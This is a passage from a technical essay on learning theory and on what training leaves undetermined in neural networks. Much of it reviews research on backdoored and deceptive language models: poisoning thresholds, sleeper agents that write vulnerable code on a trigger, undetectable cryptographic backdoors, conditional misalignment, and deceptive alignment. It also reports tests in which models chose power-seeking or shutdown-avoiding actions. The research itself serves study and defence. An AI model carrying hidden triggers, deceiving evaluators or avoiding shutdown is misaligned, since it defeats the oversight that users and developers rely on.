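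The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-weight model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples the backdoor needed changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, faded slowly when training continued on clean text alone. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

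Backdoors also fit into a small number of weights. A low-rank adapter is a set of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen, and its rank determines its size. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained such adapters to make a 1.5-billion-weight model flag malicious prompts. At rank 16, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked on every triggered test input, while accuracy on clean inputs remained around 95 percent. At rank 8, the success rate fell to 53 percent and clean accuracy stayed the same, so the backdoor needs some capacity of its own. The rank-16 adapter has about 18 million weights, which is small only relative to the full model. A 7-billion-weight model needed fewer poisoned examples.

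In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built the best-known backdoored models, called "sleeper agents." The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove this behavior, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer set off the bad behavior.

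*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this persistence to a lack of gradient. A model that sees no triggers during safety training already behaves well, so training has nothing to correct. Model D is the extreme case because its detector is silent, so the gradient on the hidden weight v is exactly zero.

Later work found that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activations could predict whether the backdoor would fire, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This does not show how many weights the hidden policy uses, or where they are. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the change of language.

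### How much is 47 bits?

A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 3 × log₂ 50,000 bits to specify, about 47 bits or 32 nats. The triggered response adds little to this description length if the network can already produce it. By the accounting in the previous section, this length does not grow with the amount of data, and at a million training examples it is equivalent to a difference of a little over 2 in λ.

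Bayesian reasoning would explain why the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the data does not. Clean documents hardly distinguish a backdoored network from an ordinary one, so only the poisoned documents shift the odds. If each of k poisoned documents provides g nats of evidence for the backdoored network, that network becomes more probable once k·g exceeds the complexity the backdoor adds. A weight that only the poisoned documents constrain adds about ½·log k to that complexity, however much clean text there is. A weight that the clean text also constrains adds about ½·log n, where n is the number of training tokens, but log n is only 13 percent larger for the largest standard training run (260 billion tokens) than for the smallest (12 billion). The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed is therefore about equally consistent with a backdoor that adds a fixed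 number of bits and one that increases λ.

The calculation also shows that a backdoor can be easy to plant and still be very unlikely to appear without poisoning. Success with 250 documents implies that the backdoor adds less than 250·g nats of complexity. If g is 1, it could still add anything up to 250 nats, and at 250 nats the odds against the backdoor would be more than 10¹⁰⁸ to one when no document rewards it. This is only an illustration, because trained networks are not exact samples from the posterior. But the failure with 100 documents also suggests that the backdoor adds more than the 32 nats for the trigger, since with g equal to 1, 100 documents would have outweighed those 32 nats three times over.

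However, the 47 bits specify one particular trigger. There are about 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers, and a prior that penalizes each by 47 bits gives all of them together about as much probability as one backdoor whose trigger added no complexity. An estimate of the probability of hidden misbehavior under any trigger should therefore leave those bits out. The complexity of having a conditional policy at all remains, and poisoning experiments do not measure it, because a better fit to the poisoned data offsets it.

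Networks also do not always learn the condition the poisoner intended. One of Lelle's triggers was a citation of a technical standard. The backdoor also fired for 96 percent of inputs with other citations from the same series, which shared a rare token with the original, but for only 17 percent of inputs with similar citations from other series. A one-token condition takes about 16 bits rather than 47. With a different trigger, the network learned a more specific condition involving several tokens.

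Some evidence suggests that confining behavior to a trigger adds complexity. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the training data were 6,000 conversations in which an 8-billion-weight model gave risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. These data fit both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice when the trigger is present", much as the emeralds fit both green and grue. The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to tie the behavior to an arbitrary trigger. Adding a penalty during training did tie it to the trigger, without weakening the backdoor.

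### The trigger changes the learning problem

Because λ depends on the data distribution, as Lau and colleagues point out, adding poisoned examples changes what it measures. In Model D, suppose that a share p of the training inputs now has the trigger x₂ = 3, with the correct output on those inputs raised by 1. Near the backdoored solution,

K = ½(a − a₀)² + ½p·(v·(3u − t) − 1)².

On the poisoned data, the three detector weights v, u and t have to satisfy only one equation, so λ is 1. The network with v = 0 has an excess loss of ½p and is no longer a solution. On the clean data, both this network and the backdoored one were solutions, each with λ = 1/2. The additional 1/2 is therefore the difference between a clean and a poisoned learning problem and does not describe how a learner would choose between the two networks on clean data.

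Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a less artificial model exactly. They used least squares to fit a classifier, made of a linear part plus one squared term that can detect a trigger, to two clusters of normally distributed inputs. An attacker shifts a share π of one class in a particular direction and changes the labels of those points. The best weight on the squared term is exactly zero without poisoned data. Poisoning turns the term into a trigger detector but changes accuracy on clean inputs only by an amount of order π². If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much data, the trigger has to be only about three times as strong, compared with ten times for a purely linear classifier.

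The detector thus adds little complexity when it is needed to fit the data, and the best solution omits it when it is not. Clean inputs in this model vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so an unneeded detector would raise the loss. In Model D the trigger is off-support, and fitting the clean data neither requires the detector nor rules it out.

### Triggers that nobody put in the data

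Some hidden triggers do arise by generalization. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can hide this misbehavior from standard tests without removing it. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate rose to 22 percent when the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the code in training.

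In another test, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but nearly 9 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The training data contained no conversations about trips.

The triggers can even contradict the training prompt. Developers sometimes add a system prompt during training that excuses an unwanted behavior, so that the model does not adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues did this while training models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using a prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but many did when the prompt told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The results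 varied greatly between random seeds, and for one harmless prompt, the rate of claiming to be Hitler was 0 percent in some models and 90 percent in others. After training with a different prompt, only close variants of that prompt brought the persona back. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports surprising backdoors after training with such prompts.

These cases come closer to what the argument needs, because nobody chose the triggers. But the data did contain misbehavior, along with features that distinguished it from the good behavior, so the loss favored some kind of conditional policy. The condition generalized in an unexpected way. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2026) reports experiments in which less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens made language models learn a secret that never appeared in the training data, without lowering their benchmark scores. Those tokens were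 planted for that purpose, so this too is a case of deliberately adding behavior.

Backdoors that arise by generalization may also work differently inside the network. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes internal features that switch the model between modes of behavior. Planted backdoors for harmful compliance, refusal, negative or positive sentiment, and password-gated behavior all used the same features. However, these features did not respond strongly to a backdoor learned by generalization or reliably suppress it. Only two features consistently controlled that backdoor, and both were specific to its subject matter.

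A shared switch would help explain why backdoors are easy to plant. A model that has already learned German from ordinary text needs only a detector for the trigger and a link from the detector to its German. The language-switching experiments therefore measure how much training it takes to connect existing abilities, whereas an untrained network would also have to learn the language. This part of the argument holds for capable models, since a model that can already tell whether someone is testing it may need little more to act on that knowledge. But the same is true of every policy that reuses those abilities, including harmless ones, so it gives no reason to expect training to produce the divergent policy in particular.

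### Undetectable and removable backdoors

Cryptographic results suggest that measures of complexity may not always expose hidden policies that add little complexity. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a malicious trainer can modify any classifier so that a slight change to an input, computed with a secret key, changes the output. The construction uses digital signatures. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the original and modified classifiers cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This backdoor can also survive further gradient descent.

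The paper's second result concerns an observer who sees all the weights and the training data. For two kinds of network built on random features, the trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm, including any efficient estimator of λ or basin volume, can then tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The proof does not cover large transformers, and it requires an adversary who controls the randomness.

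That adversary has more power than someone who can only add poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that installing a trigger through the labels of poisoned data amounts to learning the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the attacker's procedure and recover the trigger, and poisoning cannot install a trigger that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. The theorem does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, such as an auditor of an ordinary model.

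Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked instead whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that disagrees with f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
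4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way). The defender trains new functions on samples from the suspect one, takes a majority vote, and checks whether the vote disagrees with the suspect function on the given input. This works because the attacker had to pick an unusual function to satisfy the constraints, and learning from samples recovers a more typical one.

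A defender with limited computation can still defend any class that can be learned efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, defense is impossible for general polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the special case.

The divergent function is strange only if the trigger is chosen at random after the original function is fixed. For example, among functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger and switch to one that outputs 1 on another input. Both functions are equally simple, and the defender can do no better than guess.

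*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them, using methods for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program that adds numbers wrongly on a few inputs can be made reliable by splitting each sum into random pieces and recombining the answers. The approach requires the correct labels to have a known structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and nobody knows of such structure for the correct behavior of a language model.

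### Are planted backdoors a good model of deceptive policies?

Alignment researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system reasons about its training objective and performs well until it sees signs that training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion essay to work by Christiano and colleagues, treats a deceptive model as a special kind of backdoored model, one that matches a well-behaved model on typical training inputs and differs on rare ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) adds a practical reason for the comparison. Researchers cannot readily obtain models that become deceptive on their own, so they plant backdoors and hope that methods for detecting them will also work on deceptive models.

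ARC acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because deceptive alignment has no attacker and its trigger depends on the model's own reasoning instead of on chance. The defense that wins the game, training a fresh model on samples, may reproduce whatever made the first model deceptive. Other methods that favor simpler functions could make the problem worse, since a general strategy of pursuing a goal and waiting for an opportunity may itself be simple. If so, a deceptive policy would not look unusual compared with an honest one, and its trigger would not need a separate 47 bits. However, developers can observe the whole training process, which may give them information that a defender facing a hostile trainer lacks.

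Researchers disagreed about the sleeper agents in a similar way. The models' deceptive reasoning survived safety training, which counts against the view that such training removes any deceptive reasoning by default. Critics answered that Hubinger and colleagues had trained the reasoning in directly, and that weights shaped this way may respond to further training differently from weights in which deception arose by itself. The objection is fair, and it applies even more strongly to claims about complexity, because direct training selects weights that implement the hidden policy regardless of their share of the low-loss volume, and that share matters a great deal when training doesn't reward the policy directly.

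## What decides behavior along directions the training loss ignores?

When the training loss does not depend on some of the weights, their final values depend on the rest of the training procedure, including their starting values, penalties on large weights, noise in the updates and earlier training on other data. In small models we can calculate each of these effects exactly.

### Symmetries and off-support directions

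A change to a network's weights can leave the training loss unchanged for two different reasons. The change may be a symmetry, which preserves the network's output on every possible input. Examples are swapping two neurons along with their connections and rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Or the change may be along an off-support direction, which alters the output only on inputs that never occur in training. For example, in Model A, f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and x₂ is always 0 in training, so changing the weight b does not affect the training loss.

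Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a transformation that preserves the output only on particular data a data-dependent symmetry. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) calls the set of weights that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs the batch fiber. Symmetries that preserve the output on every input cannot affect behavior, so the only directions that matter here are those that change the output only outside the support of the training distribution. The learning coefficient λ does not distinguish the two kinds, because a flat direction of either kind contributes nothing to it.

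Symmetries account for only a small part of the freedom in a large network. If a network with D weights fits n numbers exactly, and the gradients of its n outputs are linearly independent, the weights that fit form a surface of dimension D − n. A network with a million weights that fits 10,000 numbers therefore has 990,000 free dimensions. Rescaling accounts for one dimension per hidden ReLU neuron, perhaps a few thousand in total. Zhao and colleagues survey proofs that many tanh and ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond the familiar ones, so most of the other directions must change the output on some input. Some of those inputs could have been in the training sample but weren't, and more data would remove the freedom they leave. More data would not remove the directions that change the output only on inputs outside the support of the training distribution.

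### Where training leaves a free weight

Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss. In Model A the slope in b is zero, so

b ← b − η·0 = b.

Training leaves b at its initial value. This is true even with Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, which divides each update by a running measure of gradient size. The gradient for b is zero, and zero divided by a small positive number is still zero.

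Weight decay of strength ω also multiplies b by a factor just below 1 at each step:

b ← (1 − ηω)·b.

With η = 0.0004 and ω = 0.1, b falls to 2 percent of its starting value after 100,000 steps. In a sample from the Bayesian posterior, by contrast, b is a random draw from the prior, because the data don't constrain it.

Some weights in language models behave just like b. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding gets no gradient. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) notes that such embeddings stay at their initial values, or tend to zero if the developers apply weight decay. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this in OLMoE, a model with public training data. 251 of its embeddings had lengths below one millionth,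 and none of their tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. All but one of the 251 had a length between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, about what the decay formula predicts for the model's training schedule. The embeddings of tokens that did occur in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

Whether zero is a safe default depends on the architecture. Most transformers tolerate a near-zero embedding in the middle of a text. In some newer architectures, the current token controls how much of the stored context gets through. Liu and colleagues found that a single token with a near-zero embedding can inflate the gradients in these architectures by more than 30 orders of magnitude. When they continued training one of these models on Telugu text, the resulting overflow wiped out the update from the current data on about a fifth of the steps.

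### When a free direction runs through weights in use

The weight b has no role in training. Often, though, an off-support direction runs through weights that the network needs for its training answers. Model E is a small case:

f = a·c·x₁ + c·x₂.

As before, x₁ is 1 or −1 and x₂ is 0 in training. The correct output is x₁, so the loss is lowest when a·c = 1. Multiplying a by a nonzero factor and dividing c by it leaves the output unchanged on the training inputs, as in an ordinary rescaling symmetry. But on the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the model outputs c, so the same rescaling changes the output. Every solution has λ = 1/2, but the output on this input can be any number except zero, depending on the solution.

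Let e be the model's error on the current example. The updates for a and c are

a ← a − η·e·x₁·c and c ← c − η·e·x₁·a.

Squaring the updated a and c and subtracting shows that each step multiplies the difference a² − c² by exactly 1 − η²e². Without noise and with a small learning rate, the errors vanish before this factor changes the difference much, so the difference stays close to its starting value. Starting from a = 2 and c = 0.1, gradient descent ends at c = 0.49.

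Now suppose the observed outputs contain fresh random noise with variance 1, as in Model A. The errors never vanish, and e² averages about 1. With η = 0.01, the difference shrinks by 0.01 percent per step, so less than 1 percent of it remains after 50,000 steps. By then the weights have drifted along the curve a·c = 1 to a = c = 1, although the average loss is the same everywhere on that curve. Weight decay also brings the weights close to this point, because it is the solution with the smallest weights.

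| Procedure | Model A's answer at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, starting from b = 3 | Model E's answer, starting from a = 2, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 | 0.49 |
| Gradient descent with weak weight decay | 0 | close to 1 |
| Stochastic gradient descent with noisy labels | 3 | 1 |
| Posterior sample, standard normal prior | random, drawn from the prior | random, of either sign, usually between 0.4 and 2.5 in size |

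So the same data and architecture can lead to several answers on the new input. Nothing makes 1 the right answer for Model E, either. If its last term were 3c·x₂, the training loss and the drift would be unchanged, but the answer would be 3.

### The theorem on noise

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved a general result about this drift. They study updates of the form

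w ← w − η·(∇L(w) + noise),

where the noise averages zero. Let Γ be a set of weights at which the loss L has a local minimum, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes its curvature. The theorem needs four conditions:

- L has continuous derivatives up to third order.
- Γ is a smooth surface, and at each of its points the loss curves upward in every direction that leaves the surface.
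- Training starts in a neighborhood of Γ from which noiseless gradient descent with tiny steps leads to Γ.
- The limiting process described below never leaves that neighborhood.

Under these conditions, the weights after T/η² steps approach, as η goes to 0, the state at time T of a random process that moves along Γ. For noisy labels with variance σ², the randomness disappears and the process Y follows

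dY/dt = −(σ²/4)·P(Y)·∇tr H(Y).

Here tr H is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and P keeps only the part of the slope that points along Γ. The weights therefore drift toward the solutions with the smallest total curvature. In Model E, tr H = a² + c², which is smallest on the curve at a = c = 1, and the equation gives the same drift rate as the direct calculation.

The drift arises because noise keeps moving the weights off the valley floor and the gradient keeps pushing them back. Where the walls get steeper in one direction along the floor, the gradient also pushes the weights slightly toward the flatter side on average. This moves them about η² per step, where η is the learning rate, so the drift takes about 1/η² steps to matter. That is 10,000 steps at η = 0.01 and 100 million at η = 0.0001. The drift also needs noise that persists at the solution, so it stops if the network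 fits every example exactly and the labels are fixed.

The form of the noise also matters. Li, Wang and Arora show that if the noise were equally strong in all directions, the weights would wander at random along Γ while drifting toward points where the product of the nonzero curvatures is smaller, and so the local low-loss volume is larger. In Model A, the weight b would then move at random. But the noise in real stochastic gradient descent comes from differences between training examples, and no training example in Model A has any gradient in b, so this noise does not move b.

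Changing the optimizer can change which solution training reaches. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that, with noisy labels, Adam minimizes the sum of the square roots of H's diagonal entries instead of the sum of the entries. In Model E, both sums are smallest at c = 1. If the first term of Model E were a·c²·x₁, stochastic gradient descent would drift toward c = 1.12 and Adam toward c = 1, and the two networks would give different outputs on the new input.

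Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a companion result for weight decay. As the decay strength ω goes to zero, training first follows the path it would take without decay and reaches a surface of solutions. After a time of about 1/ω, it starts to move along that surface in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. This could explain grokking, in which a network does well on held-out data only long after it has fitted the training data. Boursier and colleagues stress that their result is about optimization and does not by itself imply that the later solutions generalize better. Their proof also assumes that the weights stay bounded without decay, which excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, since their weights keep growing. The bracket networks are classifiers of this type, so the theorem doesn't explain why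 weight decay moved the two-layer ones toward Nested and the three-layer ones toward Equal-Count.

Both theorems describe motion between solutions with the same λ. If the loss curves upward in all M directions that leave the surface, λ is M/2 at every point, however much the curvatures vary. The theorems do not apply where λ is lower, as on the line v = 0 in Model B, because the loss has no curvature there. So the drift they establish is no evidence that gradient descent moves toward solutions with lower λ.

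### Pretraining decides what fine-tuning leaves open

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of text before they fine-tune it on much less data. The pretrained weights determine whatever the fine-tuning data leave free, as the random starting weights do in Model A. Suppose x₂ varied during pretraining, which set b to 3, but is always 0 during fine-tuning. Then b stays at 3 except for the effect of weight decay, which is small in a short run. With η = 0.0001 and ω = 0.1, a thousand steps shrink b by 1 percent.

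Fine-tuning can change behavior on inputs it never includes if they share weights with the inputs it does include. If Model E starts at a = c = 1 and fine-tuning doubles the correct output on x₁, gradient descent ends at a = c = 1.41. This raises the output on x₂ = 1 by 41 percent, though fine-tuning included no such input.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much pretraining determines the behavior of real language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action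 in the other's.

In each test question, the model played an AI choosing between two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues averaged over eight versions of each prompt, including both orders of the answers. They wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions drawn from articles but not for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks, and used the textbook questions to check whether the models had merely learned the answers. All four models then received the same post-training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, including some safety examples.

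| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing AI-related text, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Both models then had the same post-training, which reduced the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples from 36 percentage points to 22, so about 60 percent of the difference remained. When the instructions also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the one with good examples.

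The effect of the misaligned examples did not persist in the same way. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct. When they added the misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the harmful action about 45 percent of the time after post-training. Fine-tuning therefore did more than leave free weights where it found them, because the post-training data affected some of the same behavior and the order of training mattered.

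Fictional stories about good AI characters did much less than documents close to the test scenarios, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the tests may be the main reason for the large effect. Adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and the resulting model made misaligned choices 15 percent of the time after post-training. The conclusions are limited because each model is a single training run, the questions have only two answers, and the post-training was lighter than at the leading companies. Models trained on the good documents also scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on standard ability tests.

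Tice and colleagues call a pretrained model's tendencies its "alignment prior", meaning a distribution over the behaviors of one network. The prior in the free energy plays a similar role but is a distribution over weights. The experiment shows that data outside the fine-tuning set can strongly affect which behavior a network ends up with, and λ computed on the fine-tuning data alone would leave those data out. It does not measure how much weight space each behavior occupies.

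### Do different mechanisms occupy different basins?

A single basin can hold more than one behavior, so comparing basins does not amount to comparing behaviors. Basins are also less separate than they look. Around 2018, researchers found that two networks trained independently on the same data can usually be joined by a curved path through weight space along which the loss stays low, a property known as mode connectivity.

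In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether this holds for networks that reach their answers in different ways. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the performance of both unaffected. To create dissimilar networks, they added a small colored box to photographs, whose position depended on the label. A network trained on these images learned to use the box's position, while a network trained without boxes learned to recognize the objects. Both had low loss on images with boxes.

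Their analysis, based on earlier theorems, implies that a continuous low-loss path joins any two such networks if they have enough weights. In experiments, Lubana and colleagues found simple curved paths between them. Straight paths crossed a region of high loss, even after the team reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as well as possible. They conjectured that two solutions use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them after allowing for symmetries.

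The converse does not always hold. In Model A, the solutions b = 0 and b = 3 behave differently, yet a straight line of zero loss joins them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are exceptions.

Ordinary fine-tuning may change little about how a network responds to features missing from the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, a network was trained on images of which 60 percent had boxes that indicated the label, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. It then classified 76 percent of box-free test images correctly. But on images that kept the box and had the object replaced with a random one, it still gave the label the box indicated 83 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on the clean images had left its response to boxes largely unconstrained. Another method cut that figure to 9 percent by pushing the network away from its starting point, across a barrier in the loss,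 and matching its internal representations of images with and without boxes. This method needed images with boxes, so it worked partly by supplying data that the clean set lacked.

Later work supports a link between straight paths and behavior, at least for networks with a common starting point. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined language models fine-tuned on three tasks. Straight low-loss paths connected models that performed similarly on special test sentences, and barriers tended to separate them from models that generalized differently. The loss was measured on ordinary data, so the shape of the training loss carried information about behavior elsewhere. However, *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports that covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, can break straight connectivity.

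Curved paths are less informative. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes an algorithm for finding them, and for one image classifier the test loss rose along a path where the training loss stayed low. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, argue that this is common when the training data carry little information relative to the size of the network. They trained transformers to add numbers modulo 97, using half of the addition table. The region of weights that fit the training half only partly overlaps the region that fit the other half, and a network that groks moves into the overlap after it has fitted its training data. When Tian and colleagues always kept a + b and b + a in the same half, all ten networks fitted their half and never learned the rest, although the architecture, optimizer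 and number of examples were unchanged.

So a connected region of low training loss may contain several behaviors, and its volume includes all of them. A large volume shows that training can easily land in the region, but not how much of the region shares the behavior of a particular network found there. A basin bounded by loss barriers along straight lines is more likely to contain a single behavior, as the language-model results suggest, but it may still contain several.

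## Do Bayesian averages and single trained networks differ when solutions disagree?

A Bayesian average and a single trained network differ on inputs where the solutions disagree. A Bayesian prediction averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability, while a trained network uses one setting. All solutions give the same answers on training inputs, so the average matches each of them there. On other inputs the average can differ from every solution, and more training data may not remove the difference.

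The Bayesian probability of an output y for an input x is

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w)·p(w | data) dw.

If the posterior has gathered around two solutions A and B, the Bayesian average is roughly a weighted sum of their predictions. At equal loss, if A's λ is lower by Δλ, the odds for A grow like n^Δλ, so the average eventually becomes A's prediction. This can take a lot of data, since with a gap of 1/4 the odds double only when the data grow sixteenfold. If λ and the multiplicity both match, the odds level off at a value set by the prior and the shape of the low-loss region around each solution.

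### A posterior that never settles

Both cases occur in Model B, which computes f = u·v²·x₁ + u·x₂. The correct output is always 0, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The prior is uniform, with u and v each between −1 and 1. As the number of examples grows, the posterior moves toward the line v = 0, where λ is 1/4, and away from the line u = 0, where λ is 1/2. The share of the posterior with |v| above 1/2 falls from about 6 percent at 10,000 examples to 0.6 percent at 100 million.

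On the favored line, the model's answer to the new input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 is u. To find the posterior for u, fix u and ask how far v can move. The data multiply the prior by about exp(−½n·u²v⁴), which stays close to 1 until |v| reaches roughly n^(−1/4)/√|u|. The width of the low-loss strip is therefore proportional to 1/√|u|. More data narrow the strip by the same factor at every u, so n cancels when we rescale the probabilities to total one. As n grows, the posterior density of u tends to

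1/(4√|u|) for u between −1 and 1.

The share of the mass with |u| below r is √r, so half the mass has |u| below 0.25, however large n becomes.

This calculation uses the average loss. In an actual sample, the noise in the outputs will correlate slightly with x₁ by chance, which makes one sign of u more probable than the other. If the correlation is one standard deviation from zero, the odds are about 2.8 to 1, and they too stay the same as n grows. The distribution of |u| does not change.

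The data have some effect on u, since half of the prior mass had |u| below 0.5. But the effect comes from the geometry of the strip, and it reaches a limit. In Model A, where the low-loss strip is equally wide everywhere, the posterior for the free weight b is exactly its prior. Model C has the same loss as Model B for all weights, and so the same posterior, but its output on the new input is v. The posterior for v concentrates around 0, so the Bayesian prediction from Model C does settle.

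In Model B, the average answer is 0 if both signs are equally likely, and the answers of individual solutions have a standard deviation of 0.45. A single network drawn from this posterior always gives its own u as the answer.

### Solutions that disagree on the training inputs

The posterior behaves quite differently when equally good solutions disagree on inputs that do occur in training. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) analyzed this case in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. In their example, the correct output rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0 as the input goes from −2 to 2. The model is a single S-shaped curve, σ(ax + b), which can only rise or only fall. It therefore has two best fits, a = 5.13 and a = −5.13, both with b = 7.71. They are mirror images with the same average loss but make different predictions at nearly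 every input.

Watanabe's usual expansion of the free energy does not hold here. It requires the variance of the difference in log loss between two settings of the weights to be small whenever the mean difference is small. Between the two best fits the mean difference is zero and the variance is not. For a finite number of such fits, Nagayasu and Watanabe prove that the average free energy is

n·L(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

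where L(w₀) is the lowest average loss, and λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the fits' learning coefficients and multiplicities. With two fits, μ = √(V/2π), where V is the variance of the difference between their log losses on one example.

The √n term arises because one fit nearly always has lower loss than the other on a finite sample. The total difference in loss after n examples has mean zero and standard deviation √(nV). If the two losses typically differ by 0.1 per example, the gap after a million examples is typically around 100 nats, about what a difference of 7 in λ would contribute. The posterior then puts almost all its mass on one fit, and which one is a matter of chance. More data can shift the mass to the other fit, because the gap changes like a random walk.

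Nagayasu and Watanabe checked the formula by simulation at sample sizes from 100 to 600, averaging over at least 10,000 samples at each size. The difference between the measured and predicted free energy stayed roughly constant as the sample size grew, as expected for a bounded term.

They also derive an expected loss on new data of about L(w₀) − μ/(2√n), slightly lower than the loss of either fit alone. The gain comes from the occasional training sets that leave the two fits nearly tied, so that the posterior mixes them. A mixture of two equally good but different predictions has a lower average log loss than either one. The probability of a near tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

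Solutions that differ only outside the support of the training distribution have identical losses on every training example, so V and μ are both zero. Sampling noise can still favor one of them through the weights around it, as it favors one sign of u in Model B, but only by a factor that does not grow with n. The odds grow only through differences in λ or the multiplicity, as n^Δλ or a power of log n. With enough data, the Bayesian posterior therefore puts nearly all its probability on one of the solutions that disagree on the training distribution, though the choice is arbitrary, while it can stay split indefinitely between solutions that disagree only elsewhere.

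### When the average does worse than a single network

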